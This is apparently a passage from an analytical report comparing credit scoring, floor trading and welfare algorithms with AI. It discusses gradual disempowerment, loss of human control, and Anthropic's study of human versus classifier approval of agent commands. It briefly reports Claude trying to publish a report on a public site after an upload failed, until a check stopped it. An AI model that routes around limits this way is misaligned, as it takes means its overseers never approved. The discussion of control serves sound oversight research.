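When the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor in March 2020, trading continued electronically, giving researchers a rare chance to test what the people still working on the floor had contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared shares that lost floor trading with a control group, before and after the closure.

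The comparison was necessary because the pandemic was disrupting every market at the time. If the average spread rose by 10 cents on the affected shares and 8 cents on the others, for example, only the extra 2 cents would count as an effect of the closure. Brogaard and colleagues found that spreads and pricing errors increased on the affected shares relative to the control group. Pricing errors, which are temporary gaps between a share's price and its underlying value, increased by 2 to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works.

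The exchange reopened parts of the floor at different times, so the researchers could look for the reason. Their results suggest that people pass on useful information when they meet in person. Roesch adds that clients can give floor brokers some latitude in carrying out an order. A pension fund might tell a broker to buy a large block of shares but wait if the price looks wrong, without having to define "wrong" in advance.

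The comparison can't rule out that the pandemic affected the two groups of shares differently for some other reason. The study also can't show how a market would perform if people made most of the trades again, because it measured only the value of a small number of people working alongside fast software.

The floor began to reopen on 26 May, about nine weeks after it closed. The exchange could bring people back quickly because the building, the rules and the brokers' business relationships were still there. All three might have been gone if the floor had stayed closed for years.

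Closing the floor caused no significant drop in the exchange's market share, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). Customers may have expected the floor to reopen, or the loss in quality may have been too small for them to move their business. Either way, people on the floor can improve a market without giving customers enough reason to choose the exchange that keeps them.

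### Systems with one owner

The welfare agencies found it easier to stop. Australia's government ended Robodebt's averaging, a court struck down the legal basis for SyRI, and Rotterdam withdrew its own model. In each case an order to one public body was enough. Credit scoring and the race for speed in trading would have continued even if any one bank had given up scores or any one trading firm had slowed down.

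The cases differed in more than ownership. Courts or auditors had found serious faults in the welfare systems, and the people those systems flagged got little benefit from them. Credit scores and automated trading saved many customers time and money, so there was less pressure to remove them. A comparison of so few cases can't separate the effect of having one owner from the effect of having an obviously bad system.

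Each social network has one owner, which can turn off its ranking without coordinating with anyone. But ranking is commercially successful, so the owner needs a reason to turn it off, or a court order. When Meta turned ranking off for the users in its 2020 experiment, they spent much less time on its platforms.

A single body can sometimes also change a market-wide system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy so many mortgages that their regulator could open the market to a different credit score by changing what the two companies accept. The settlement with RealPage changed pricing software for many landlords at once because they all had the same supplier. In both cases, regulators changed how the software worked but left it in place.

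### Whether persistence shows that the system is better

A system may also last because people are better off with it. Someone who can get a loan decision in minutes may not want to wait a week for an officer's opinion.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected more broadly to claims of lock-in. Arthur had used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an inferior standard that survived because employers, typists and teachers all adopted it. He cited reports that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for this advantage was weak and some of it came from the Dvorak keyboard's inventor. In a 1956 US government test, typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

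Their argument also applies when the alternative is better. If it would save a bank $1 million but cost $3 million to adopt, the bank is right to keep its current method. If the savings were much larger than the cost, somebody could usually make money by organising the switch. Arthur would reply that the savings depend on how many others have switched. A new method can look worse than the old one simply because nobody has spent 30 years improving it.

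Persistence alone therefore can't settle the matter, and direct comparisons are more useful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac describe both new credit scores as more predictive than Classic FICO, yet lenders had to wait more than three years after validation to use either. The delay is good evidence of lock-in, but only to a particular score. The floor closure suggests that a market can work better with some people in it than with none. Neither result implies that loan officers would predict repayment better than a score, and the evidence on automatic quoting suggests that specialists publishing prices by hand served investors worse than automatic quoting did.

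Lock-in explains some of the rules within automated markets better than it explains automation itself. Exchanges could match orders in short batches, which Aquilina and colleagues expected to lower trading costs, but most still fill the earliest order first. The SEC thinks Rule 611 may have encouraged this practice. If the SEC repeals the rule and exchanges still don't try anything else, either traders prefer the current system or something else is keeping it in place.

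## What this implies for human control of advanced AI

The assumption that people will keep the final say over advanced AI often rests on the claims that giving it up would require a decision and that the people asked to decide would refuse. Advanced AI here means general systems that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. Having the final say means having both the legal right and the practical ability to stop or redirect these systems.

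The five cases cast doubt on both claims. Mortgage lenders came to rely on scores although nobody asked them to give up their officers' judgement. Officials asked the Australian Cabinet to approve a scheme that would run with far fewer staff, and the Cabinet agreed.

### The argument, premise by premise

The cases support an argument with three premises:

1. Effective authority can move to software without anyone deciding to hand it over.
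2. The pressures that moved it in lending, trading and the other fields also act on people who use advanced AI.
3. Taking authority back costs more the longer an arrangement lasts.

If all three hold, people could lose the final say over advanced AI without anyone asking them, and could find it too difficult to recover by the time they notice. The argument removes one reason for confidence that this won't happen, the belief that a handover would require permission, but it doesn't show that it will.

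Mortgage lending alone is enough to show that authority can move to algorithms without an explicit decision to delegate it. But this was authority over individual loans. People at Freddie Mac still chose the thresholds, and a regulator later opened the market to a different score. The people at the top kept the ability to change the rules in all five cases, though changing them sometimes took years. The final say over advanced AI usually means control at this higher level, over whether to build a system, what it may do and when to switch it off. The argument applies at that level only if many small transfers add up to a loss of control over the rules themselves. The closest example is the score of 660, which became a firm boundary even though Freddie Mac hadn't intended it to.

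The pressures in these cases had little to do with how the software worked. A lender that read every file was slower than its competitors. A property manager had to explain refusing a recommendation but not accepting one. The same pressures apply to a company whose staff check each step of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let software approve the agent's actions submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the setting, so part of the gap may reflect who they are, but even half of it would be hard for a competitor to ignore. The damage an agent can do gives companies a reason to keep somebody watching. A wrong score loses a bank one loan, but an agent with access to a company's systems can delete its records.

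Reversing a delegation doesn't always become harder. Several of the welfare systems could each be ended by a single order because each had one owner, but no single bank could end credit scoring. Advanced AI has features of both. A few companies supply the most capable models, so a regulator could change the way many customers use them at once, as the settlement with RealPage did for landlords. But each customer builds its own work around the models, and the suppliers compete across national borders, so an order that binds one supplier may only send its customers to another.

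The premises therefore hold often enough to make the assumption unsafe by default, but they don't show how likely a loss of control is.

### Gradual disempowerment

The five cases leave open whether people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They start by asking why these institutions serve people at all.

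Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that institutions can't run without people. A coffee shop serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, wages would stop reaching most people, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

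Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them reason to pay for schools and to avoid orders that soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a change in their government's source of revenue.

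Ideologies that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them, which has limited the harm culture can do. But if AI systems produced an ideology and passed it on, it wouldn't need healthy followers to spread.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would move the problem to the state. People who used to fund the government would depend on it, and would have less to bargain with if it ignored their interests. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying.

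Competition drives the process, since firms and countries that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't. Expectations speed it up, because if students think AI will soon do a job, they stop training for it, and employers then have fewer people to choose from and more reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but decide little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

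The histories of lending and trading support what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition. None of the five cases can test their claim about dependence, because the institutions involved still needed people. Lenders needed borrowers, landlords needed tenants, and the government that ran Robodebt needed votes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people, so that claim rests on theory and partial analogies.

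*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar path. AI systems begin with e-mails and administrative tasks, then supervise departments, and finally manage supply chains that no person could follow. Companies replace managers with AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because refusing would put them at a disadvantage. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like shutting down the power grid. This is drift across a whole economy, followed by lock-in. Hendrycks and colleagues assert the sequence more than they document it. They add that a government that removed AI from its armed forces might leave the country unable to defend itself, a pressure absent from the five cases.

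### The case against gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Tom Davidson set out a detailed critique in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough. He accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money to spend would also still determine which films, news and ideas find an audience.

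Kulveit and colleagues partly answer both points. English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs, so owning assets may not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. Culture also shapes what consumers want, so a person who has watched AI-made programmes since childhood may freely choose more of them.

Davidson agrees that power could become extremely concentrated, because most people own little capital. His main objection is that he doesn't see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued aims their developers or users didn't intend. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would hear about the danger in advance, and only a few dozen people would need to reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which everyone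 loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If Davidson is right, the assumption that people will keep the final say holds for only a few people. The five cases fit this view better than the view that everyone loses control. Branch officers lost influence over loans, while the people who set rules at Freddie Mac gained it.

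Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. Share trading offers some support for this, since automatic quotes saved investors money. But Robodebt shows that a system aligned with the organisation that runs it can still harm the people it decides about. The software worked as designed, and hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debts.

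He also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have capable AI to help them. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the flaw. Those systems would either fix it or turn out to be untrustworthy enough to pose a more familiar danger. The cases give mixed support to the idea that people respond in time. Legislators restricted rent-setting software about three years after journalists exposed it. But government lawyers questioned Robodebt's method in 2014, and the department kept using it until 2019.

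Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario he was criticising. In it, about 20 companies sell advanced AI, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term downsides. People who want blunter advice can buy it, but they launch fewer AI businesses and lose ground to people who use the flattering assistants. He found the scenario more plausible than he had expected.

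Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues from a sociologist's perspective for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without strikes, political movements or serious conflict, which would be unusual for a change of this size. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect to happen, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a bank, so fear of losing control to AI could provoke a reaction long before anyone loses it.

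All five cases involved some resistance or correction. Renters sued, a Dutch digital rights group took Meta to court, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model. A forecast that omits such reactions is incomplete. But outside the welfare cases, opposition mostly changed how the software worked without removing it, so resistance doesn't guarantee that decisions return to people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to permanent disempowerment into steps: consequential authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose every realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. People who have delegated a great deal may still have effective decision rights, other systems or staff to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The five histories provide evidence about the transfer of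 authority and, to a lesser extent, about how hard it is to reverse, but none shows a permanent loss of influence.

### Where the comparison understates the danger

A credit score could replace only a loan officer's judgement of a borrower, so the officer could find other work and people elsewhere in the bank could still notice that the scores were failing. Advanced AI could take over the officer's next job and a bank auditor's job at the same time. In the Robodebt scandal, lawyers, tribunal members, journalists and a royal commission each exposed part of the problem. If people in those roles all relied on similar AI systems, the systems might all miss the same mistake.

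People also chose the targets of the older systems. Someone at Facebook, for example, decided how many likes an angry reaction was worth. A general system can propose the target, write the rules and draft the report on whether they worked. A manager who approves all three keeps formal authority over the policy, but may influence it no more than a loan officer with 96 seconds per file influences a lending decision.

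An AI agent can also pass part of its task to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that in a long chain, each agent may forward instructions without questioning them, so a small misunderstanding at the start reaches the end uncorrected. The person who gave the first instruction may not know the last agent exists.

Older systems such as scorecards had no goals of their own, in the sense that they never looked for another way to reach a result, as agents do. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a separate check stopped it. The example doesn't depend on the model seeking power, but it shows why a person who approves a task may not have approved the means.

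### Where the comparison overstates it

Dutch tax officials received risk scores without reasons. An AI system that works in ordinary language can give reasons and answer follow-up questions, so a reviewer could ask which payslip it used. The explanation may not match what produced the answer, but the reviewer can still check the payslip the system cites.

AI can also help people oversee decisions, as it did for reviewers of debt cases in court. Software can check every line of a contract or a program, which no manager has time to do, and flag the doubtful ones, but this helps only if a person still judges the flagged lines.

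Advanced AI is getting far more public attention than the older cases did. The letters that brought credit scores into mortgage lending were covered mainly by the trade press, whereas CBS News covered gradual disempowerment in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. People building the technology are also raising alarms. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. None of the companies behind the five systems is on record asking for anything similar. But attention doesn't ensure restraint, since the SEC's rule favouring automatic quotes also followed a long public debate.

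AI's unreliability may partly protect people for now. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that today's agents are highly capable but unreliable, which makes a sudden takeover unlikely. Waymo's driverless taxis became reliable by starting in a few Phoenix suburbs with new roads and good weather. Skorburg expects companies to make AI reliable in a similar way, by reorganising human work to suit it, and considers this a greater worry than a rebellion. Lenders made a similar change when they turned letters, interviews and impressions into facts that a program could add up. Once an organisation has arranged its work around what the software can handle, returning decisions to people means rearranging that work again.

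### Who approves what AI agents do now

Some of the best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

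By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. But about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. People did use their judgement on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, although some rejections may have reflected changed preferences more than mistakes in the plan.

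Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They gave the same commands to a classifier, software that sorts each action into safe or unsafe. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

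| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so having a person review what the classifier let through would have helped even less than the testers' overall rate suggests. As their attention faded, the share of dangerous commands they caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

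The testers weren't working on their own projects, and programmers with something to lose might check commands more carefully. The totals also leave out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters for the same reason spoiled outputs did in the loan officer example. Anthropic also sells the product. It supports its case with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those the classifier had checked. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

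On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In those sessions, the agent acts without asking unless the classifier flags the action. Users who had never chosen a setting received a notice, and anyone can switch back with a keystroke. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

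This history combines drift with an explicit decision. Users gradually gave up checking as they approved thousands of commands quickly and adopted convenient rules. The company then studied this behavior, published the evidence and formally moved the task to software. It told users far more than most mortgage lenders told their loan officers. But the right to approve each command had belonged to users, and the company made the choice for those who ignored the notice.

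As users gain experience with an AI agent, they approve more of its actions automatically but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a February 2026 report on an earlier Anthropic study. They seem to move from checking each step to watching for problems. The report doesn't establish how many problems they catch.

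OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help. The rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents do. They also don't measure who decides what to research.

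OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. These people have formal authority, but their effective authority depends partly on where they get their information. If an agent monitors a training run and writes the summary, the person who decides whether to continue is like a loan officer who sees only the software's figures.

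### Recording each delegation, with an expiry date

Nobody at the bank that drifted into automatic refusals ever had to state that officers would stop judging loans. A recorded delegation would require that statement. It would list the decisions that pass to software, the person responsible, the limits and the human judgement the organisation expects to lose. Tomašev and colleagues similarly define delegation between people and AI as a transfer of authority that comes with responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries. For AI agents, the record would also have to cover whether they may delegate further.

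Canada already requires published assessments before departments use automated decision systems. Adding an expiry date would mean that an arrangement ends unless somebody renews it, rather than continuing until somebody objects. The people who want to keep it would then have to make the case. Under the RealPage settlement, by contrast, the restrictions lapse after seven years while the pricing software continues.

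None of the five cases tested an expiry date. It could fail because a manager with 200 renewals due in December may approve them all, just as programmers approved 97% of requests. Asking fewer, larger questions would help, since the same programmers rejected 39% of plans. Fixed renewal dates also don't account for changes between renewals. If a bank doubles each officer's caseload in March, the officers' influence changes even though the software doesn't, so a large change in time per case should also trigger a review.

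The threat of expiry also has to be credible. If no one can do the work without the software, the organisation will renew regardless of what the review finds.

### Measuring how many errors people catch

Other organisations could use Anthropic's experiment as a model. A bank, for example, could plant loan files with known mistakes among real ones, count how many its officers catch, and make sure no planted file leads to an actual loan. It would also need to count the correct recommendations that officers overturn.

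Measuring a catch rate with planted errors is practical for a group but not for one person. To know the rate to within about ten percentage points, a bank needs roughly 100 planted errors. An officer who reviews 50 files a day, with one planted in every 100, would take 200 working days to see that many. Twenty officers together would take ten. The bank could also use the results to set a limit on workload. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and evidence like the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers could help answer that question.

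Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to know the right answer. That is feasible for a dangerous command or a false income figure, but much harder for a research plan whose value nobody will know for years.

Measuring how well human reviewers perform doesn't necessarily keep people in charge. Anthropic measured its reviewers, found that they caught little, and gave most of the work to software. If the figures are right, that made users safer. Another organisation could respond to the same evidence by giving reviewers fewer cases and more time. Measurement prevents an organisation from claiming a human safeguard that doesn't work, but the organisation still has to decide what to do next.

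### Practising without the software

Amsterdam could drop its welfare model because caseworkers were still choosing whom to investigate. An organisation that has fully automated its decisions would need staff to regularly make some of them unaided, so that it could still do without the model.

If the hypothetical bank that grew from 320 to 6,400 applications a day kept its original 20 officers, they could read only 5% of them. A realistic plan would specify in advance which 5% they would read if the scoring system failed, and what would happen to the other applicants. In normal times, the officers could practise on a random 5% of applications without seeing the score. The bank would also learn how well people judge on their own, which it needs to know before deciding whether returning to human judgement would be an improvement.

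Nobody can trade by hand at the speed of a modern exchange, so the fallback there is to pause trading. For an AI agent that manages a company's computers, the fallback might be to stop the agent and run only essential services until people understand what it changed. Staff would need to rehearse this, or they might make the fault worse, as Knight Capital's staff did.

Spare staff and rehearsals cost money, and a firm that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. Regulators could require them of every firm in a market, as they require trading pauses on every American exchange. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty between countries. The more a restriction on AI costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that refuse. The researchers expect such rules, including mandatory human oversight, to serve "mostly as stopgaps".

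One proposal is to measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Other proposals include faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent. Such a delegate would itself hold delegated authority, so the person it represents would need some way to check what it agreed to.
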